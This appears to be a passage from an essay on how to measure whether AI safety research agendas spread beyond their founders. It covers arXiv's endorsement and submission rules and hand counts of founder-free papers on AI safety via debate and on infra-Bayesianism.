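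arXiv's endorsement rule favours people with connections. A founder's student can ask the founder for an endorsement, while someone who learned the agenda from forum posts and works alone may know nobody who can give one. The rule tends to keep out the people whose papers would be the best evidence of independent uptake. An endorsement also creates a tie between endorser and author that publication records don't show, because endorsements are private.

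Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Someone converting 60 posts into papers would need two and a half years to submit them all, unless coauthors submitted some.

arXiv submissions did not fall in the first month of the author cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, up from 40,363 in September and about twice the 20,569 that Boboris reports for September 2024. An agenda's arXiv papers would have had to roughly double over those two years to keep the same share of submissions, so a modest increase is weak evidence of growing interest.

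### Who the review rule affects

Elazar and Antoniak estimated which subjects stood to lose the most preprints under the October 2025 rule. They used a language model to identify reviews from titles and abstracts, counting position papers as reviews, and took each paper's topic from OpenAlex. "Safety Research" had the highest share of reviews, at 59.7 percent, compared with 33.8 percent for education and 2.6 percent for computational mechanics.

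The 59.7 percent figure is for "Safety Research," which isn't necessarily AI safety. Elazar and Antoniak don't define the topic, and OpenAlex classifies research in every field, so it could include work on accidents as well as on AI. The labels can also mislead, since many papers under "health informatics" were about education and related social topics instead of health care.

The percentage also doesn't predict how many papers will be lost, because some reviews will pass peer review and reach arXiv later. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on rejected submissions but didn't get it, so their study covers only papers that arXiv posted, and they can't show how often moderators were already rejecting reviews.

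They also question whether the rule addresses arXiv's stated reason for it, the flood of machine-written papers. Reviews were more likely than other papers to have machine-written abstracts, but there were far fewer reviews. For computer science in 2025, they estimated that 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers had machine-written abstracts. The rule can therefore cover a careful conceptual paper by a human author but not a machine-written report of an experiment.

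One of the researchers checked 20 randomly chosen OpenAlex author profiles and found errors in 9, mostly because OpenAlex had merged a junior researcher with a senior one of a similar name. The Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 26 to 66 percent. Such errors affect every measure that depends on knowing who wrote what. OpenAlex's topic labels were more reliable, with errors in 2 of 20 papers.

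At an error rate of 45 percent, about five of the twelve authors in the ten-paper example would have a faulty profile, so checking only the founders' names by hand isn't enough. Elazar and Antoniak moved their results about authors to an appendix, with a warning. For an agenda with a few dozen authors, checking every profile against the papers is better.

### When a missing preprint is evidence about the idea

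A missing preprint is evidence about an idea only if someone could have posted one with reasonable effort and chose not to. Suppose the founders publish regularly on arXiv and have turned six of eight posts of similar age and type into preprints. The other two probably seemed less promising to them, or less worth another hundred hours of work. A missing preprint means little if the author has no endorser, or if the post is an essay that arXiv would class as a position paper. And if arXiv rejected a submission, the author plainly thought the work worth converting.

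The absence of papers by outsiders is more informative, if outsiders were free to publish. Reports of new experiments don't fall under the review rule, and many machine-learning researchers already have arXiv accounts. If none of them has posted an experiment on an easily tested idea after five years, arXiv's moderators probably aren't the reason. That conclusion is harder to draw about a mathematical agenda such as infra-Bayesianism, which began on the forum, because fewer people have the background to contribute and some of them may publish only there.

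It therefore makes sense to check the forum for outsiders before concluding that there are none. If a stranger to the founders proves one of their conjectures in a post, that is independent uptake, whether or not the proof reaches arXiv. arXiv's rules also have much less effect on a yearly count of such posts than on a count of preprints. If outsiders kept posting after October 2025 but stopped submitting preprints, the rules would be the more likely cause. The rules could not explain a halt in posting that began years earlier.

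## The measures applied by hand to two agendas

AI safety via debate began as an arXiv paper, and infra-Bayesianism as a series of forum posts. A small count of the papers on each shows roughly how the measures work in practice.

An arXiv paper counts if it proposes, tests or proves something about the idea itself, but not if it only lists the idea among others. The debate count also uses the earlier narrow rule, which requires a less capable judge and so excludes multi-agent debate. The search ran up to late October 2026.

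Both counts include only papers that a search found, so an outside paper on some part of an agenda may exist even if the search found none. The debate count is rougher because it gives only the leading institution for each paper, and anyone relying on a row should first check it against the paper's title page.

### AI safety via debate

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, with an analogy to complexity theory. If the debaters were perfect, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge could settle only questions in NP without debate, meaning those whose answers are quick to check given a proof. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten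 digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

The original theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which isn't practical. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. These protocols worked for a more limited class of problems. The same three people extended that class in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), where one debater breaks a problem into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be right.

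In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) asked what else would have to be true before a company could rely on debate to stop an AI agent from sabotaging its research. For example, doing well at debate would have to imply that the agent was mostly honest. Irving is also an author of this paper.

People other than debate's founders ran most of the experiments on it. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that it did help, using questions from the same collection. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. Arnesen and colleagues reviewed these results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and trained models specifically to debate. Kenton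 and colleagues had weaker language models judge stronger ones in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Kovařík and Carey had earlier modelled the conditions under which the truth wins in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019).

| Paper | Year | Founders present | Authors who had written with a founder | Leading institution | Type of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
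| Irving and colleagues | 2018 | all three | – | OpenAI | proposes |
| Kovařík and Carey | 2019 | none | none known | Oxford | extends |
| Parrish and colleagues | 2022 | none | Perez | New York University | tests |
| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | none | Bowman | New York University | tests |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | 2023 | Irving | – | Google DeepMind | extends |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | none | Perez, Bowman | University College London | tests |
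| Kenton and colleagues | 2024 | none | Brown-Cohen | Google DeepMind | tests |
| Arnesen and colleagues | 2024 | none | none known | New York University | tests |
| *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | 2025 | Irving | – | Google DeepMind | extends |
| Buhl and colleagues | 2025 | Irving | – | UK AI Security Institute | applies |

All ten papers use the idea, and none is known to have started as a forum post. Some later work on debate appeared on the forum first, including a 2020 progress report by Christiano and Beth Barnes, which *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites alongside the arXiv papers.

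Six of the ten papers have no founder among their authors, so the founder-free share is 60 percent, as in the invented example. The Wilson interval is again 31 to 83 percent, which is wide because there are so few papers.

At least nine more papers from 2025 and 2026 meet the rule. One of them, by Carro and colleagues, is founder-free, but the count doesn't show whether the other eight have a founder as an author. The founder-free share would be 7 of 19 (37 percent) if all eight do and 15 of 19 (79 percent) if none do.

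Two of the eight are broad experiments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. People judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. When a consultant disagreed with people who held mainstream views, those people's accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. The remaining experiments are *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), whose title suggests a refutation.

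The last four of the eight are theoretical. One is *Debate is efficient with your time*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) builds on the prover-estimator protocol, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version with cross-examination. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that adding a second debater can't make it possible to check a claim without revealing private information, although it can make an argument much shorter to check.

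It matters who wrote these four. In the table, none of the five experimental papers published after 2018 has a founder as an author, but Irving is an author of both papers that introduce new protocols. If outsiders wrote the new theory as well, debate would depend much less on him.

Some papers did not quite meet the rule. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) calls debate "an early approach" and then turns to its own framework, so the citation counts as a mention. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) is harder to classify. It describes a version of debate in which each system can inspect the other's internals for signs of deception, but this is one of eleven proposals. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers interactive proofs as a replacement, so it belongs more to the wider search for ways to supervise AI systems than to debate.

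### Founders' collaborators and employers

Counting early collaborators as founders only slightly changes the share of debate papers with no founder as an author. Counting Barnes does not change it, because Barnes is not an author of any of the ten papers. Counting Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, who developed the theory with Irving, lowers it to 50 percent, because the paper by Kenton and colleagues then has a founder among its authors.

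Collaboration distance makes a much larger difference. Ethan Perez had written a paper with Irving about finding faults in language models, and Samuel Bowman had written one with Amodei and more than 40 other people. Excluding everyone who had already written with a founder leaves only two papers, one by Kovařík and Carey and one by Arnesen and colleagues, which lowers the share to 20 percent. Ignoring papers with more than ten authors removes Bowman's direct link and brings back Michael and colleagues' paper, which raises the share to 30 percent.

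These links came from work on other subjects. Within the ten debate papers, no chain of coauthors connects the groups at New York University and University College London to a founder, and five of the ten papers have no connection to a founder at all. The 20 percent figure therefore reflects how widely Irving and Amodei collaborate more than who brought these people to debate. It may still reflect some influence, since Perez and Irving could have discussed debate while working on something else.

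Irving's changes of employer also make the agenda look more widespread. Irving was at OpenAI in 2018, at Google DeepMind by 2023 and at the UK AI Security Institute by 2025. Six institutions led the ten papers, and the effective number of institutions is 4.5. Nobody at DeepMind or the AI Security Institute had published one of these papers before Irving arrived. Crediting the four papers from those two institutions to OpenAI, where Irving first proposed debate, lowers the effective number to 2.8.

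New York University led three of the founder-free papers, and Oxford, University College London and DeepMind led one each, which gives an effective number of institutions of 3.0. DeepMind's paper is the one by Kenton and colleagues, and Irving may have brought the idea there. Without DeepMind, the effective number is 2.3.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which gives exact probabilities for what will happen. The usual guarantees require one of them to be true. That is unrealistic for a learner in the real world, which is far more complicated than anything the learner can represent and may contain other agents that are trying to predict it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. For each action *x*, it allows a whole set *h*(*x*) of probability distributions over outcomes. In the simplest version, the learner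 values an action by its expected reward *r* under the worst distribution in the set, and chooses the action with the highest value:

max over *x* of min over *P* in *h*(*x*) of E<sub>*P*</sub>[*r*].

Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Someone may be changing the probabilities within those ranges before each play. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the learner plays the second machine.

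Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out the theory in forum posts, starting with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in August 2020. Appel posts as "Diffractor", one of the most prolific authors in Kirchner and colleagues' foundations cluster. The first arXiv paper in this count came almost four years later.

That paper, Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), is a master's thesis about a learner who repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. It bounds the learner's regret, which is how far the learner's reward falls short of the best reward guaranteed by the true hypothesis. For a large class of problems, regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to a much wider range of decisions and improved the earlier bound, but did not address how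 long the computation takes. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case solvable in polynomial time and showed that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard.

These papers show clear progress, since each answers a question the previous one left open. But Kosoy is an author of all three, so the citations between them are self-citations. A fourth paper, Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), is a borderline case because its hypotheses allow several answers to a question but assign no probabilities to them.

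Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) wrote the only founder-free paper that meets the rule, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They built a simple infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. In one experiment, the more rewarding of two actions could carry a small chance of a catastrophic loss. When 99 percent of the simulated worlds had this risk, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that expected only 1 percent of them to have it had a median regret of 609.6.

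A Bayesian agent with the right expectation did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage was protection against a bad starting assumption. This protection made it do worse when danger was rare. When only 1 percent of worlds were dangerous, its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that expected this.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also represent missing knowledge as a set of probability distributions and study worst-case values. But they take their mathematics from older work on imprecise probability and cite Appel and Kosoy only once, in a sentence about related research. The citation is a mention, so the paper is not counted.

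| Paper | Year | Founders present | Known link to a founder | Institutions | Use or mention | Forum connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | 2024 | Kosoy | – | Hebrew University | use | Kosoy announced it there |
| Appel and Kosoy | 2025 | both | – | CORAL, Technion | use | Kosoy announced it there |
| *Ambiguous Online Learning* | 2025 | Kosoy | – | Technion, CORAL | borderline | none found |
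| Wyeth and Hutter | 2025 | none | thank Kosoy | Waterloo, Google DeepMind, Australian National University | mention | Wyeth posted about the topic first |
| Aryal and colleagues | 2026 | none | none found | 14 universities and colleges | use | builds on forum posts |
| Kosoy and Pathak | 2026 | Kosoy | – | Technion, CORAL | use | none found |

CORAL is the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, where Kosoy leads research. If the borderline paper is included, one of five papers is founder-free, or 20 percent, with a Wilson interval of 4 to 62 percent. If it is left out, the count is one of four. Adding Wyeth and Hutter's paper to the five as a use would give two of six. Treating Vinayak Pathak as a founder doesn't change these counts, because Pathak's only paper among them is with Kosoy.

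Searching titles and abstracts for "infra-Bayesian" would have found only one of the six papers in the table, Aryal and colleagues', and produced a founder-free share of 100 percent, far above the share found by hand. The founders' papers use terms such as "imprecise" and "robust" instead, and Kosoy and Pathak note that "imprecise bandits" later became "robust bandits".

### Fourteen institutions and one team

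Aryal and colleagues' paper has 15 authors, one from each of 14 institutions, from MIT to the University of Buenos Aires, and one independent researcher. The effective number of institutions is therefore also 14, compared with 3.0 for debate across six papers. But the 14 institutions took part in a single project. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago mentored the group through the research programme SPAR, which provided all the funding and logistical support together with the organisation Kairos. Counting SPAR as the host reduces the number to one.

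The founders' four papers list three institutions, with an effective number of 2.8, but much of this variety comes from Kosoy's education. Kosoy wrote the thesis at Hebrew University, then became a doctoral student at the Technion while working at CORAL. Kosoy writes on LessWrong that "my PhD research and my CORAL/ALTER research are one and the same". ALTER is another organisation where Kosoy directs AI research.

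Funding gives somewhat better evidence of independence. Appel and Kosoy acknowledge support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the British research agency ARIA and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation. None of these funders appears in Aryal and colleagues' statement of support, although they could have funded SPAR or Kairos indirectly.

Five of Aryal and colleagues' 14 references are forum posts about infra-Bayesianism or the wider research programme it belongs to, and none is an arXiv paper by Kosoy or Appel. A citation database that ignores forum posts would therefore show no link between the agenda and the only outside paper. The references also credit one founding post to "Appel" and another to "Diffractor", Appel's pseudonym, so software would count two people unless it matched the names.

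Two of the five posts are by Brittany Gelb, who is not a founder. This is a small sign of a community forming, since newcomers have started to learn from someone other than Kosoy and Appel. In their introduction, the founders now recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of their own sequence. They also write that some of the original results are "not covered anywhere else", so those results are still not on arXiv.

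### What the forum adds

The forum shows much wider interest than arXiv does. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists 69 posts from August 2020 to December 2025. Kosoy or Appel wrote or cowrote 22 of them, other people wrote 41, and the page names no author for the remaining six. The share written without either founder is therefore between 59 and 68 percent, about three times the share on arXiv.

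The share of posts written by people other than the founders has risen over time. In 2020 and 2021, the founders wrote 14 posts and other people wrote 4. From 2022 to 2025, the founders wrote 8 and others wrote 37. The search would have found no arXiv paper written without a founder before May 2026, so anyone who relied on arXiv alone could have concluded that the idea had never spread beyond its founders.

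Not all of these posts are independent uptake. Many explain the theory to beginners, some only contain proofs for another post, and one is an essay on the history of rationalism. Named outsiders contributed 14 posts in 2025, and Gelb wrote 9 of them. Counting Gelb as an early collaborator would lower the founder-free share from 59 to 46 percent, so this decision matters much more on the forum than on arXiv.

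Kosoy also recruited people directly, advertising a job explaining infra-Bayesianism, a position for a mathematician, a research prize and places on mentorship programmes between 2022 and 2025. One of the outside posts is an entry for the prize. Another, *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, came out of a fellowship, develops an idea of Kosoy's and thanks Kosoy for reading drafts. It tries several ways to repair problems in the idea and reports that none worked, which makes it a real test, although the work began with a founder.

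Other posts are better evidence of independence. David Matolcsi published a "mostly critical review" in 2023 and a separate objection to the theory's monotonicity principle. Two years later, Marcus Ogren posted about a non-monotonic version of one of its branches. If Ogren was responding to Matolcsi, outsiders were working on problems that other outsiders had raised. johnswentworth offered $500 for an explanation of the theory in game-theoretic terms, which suggests that at least one person outside the founders' circle wanted to understand it enough to pay.

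### Where the measures agree and conflict

| Measure | Debate | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|
| Founder-free papers | 6 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| Also excluding founders' known coauthors | 2 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| Institutions on founder-free papers | 4 | 14 |
| Effective number of those institutions | 3.0 | 14 |
| Separate groups of authors behind those papers | 3 | 1 |

Debate appears to have spread further than infra-Bayesianism in published research, judging by the founder-free share, the number of separate groups, and repeated work by the same outsiders. Julian Michael, for example, led one debate experiment in 2023 and was an author of another in 2024. Nobody outside the founders' circle has yet written a second infra-Bayesian paper in this sample.

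Debate has a larger share of founder-free papers than infra-Bayesianism, possibly because debate is easier to test, while most work on infra-Bayesianism requires advanced mathematics. Debate's two-year head start doesn't explain the difference. Six years after each agenda was first stated, four of the six debate papers in the table were founder-free, compared with one of the four infra-Bayesianism papers.

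The institution counts suggest the opposite, but only because of how SPAR assembled one team. Collaboration distance makes the two agendas look equally dependent on their founders, at 20 percent each, but this is unfair to debate because Irving and Amodei have worked with far more people than Kosoy and Appel have. A fairer test would count only coauthors who had worked with a founder on the agenda itself, and would report links through work on other subjects separately.

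A full study would start with the eight unsorted debate papers, because sorting them could change the founder-free share by about 40 percentage points. It would then cover every paper that cites the founding works, including papers that cite only the forum posts, and search for the newer names of infra-Bayesian ideas. Two readers would separately apply the inclusion rule and sort the forum posts into explanations, criticisms and new results. They could also ask authors how they first learned of the idea. Rapoport's answer would be especially useful, because the evidence of infra-Bayesian uptake on arXiv currently comes from one project.
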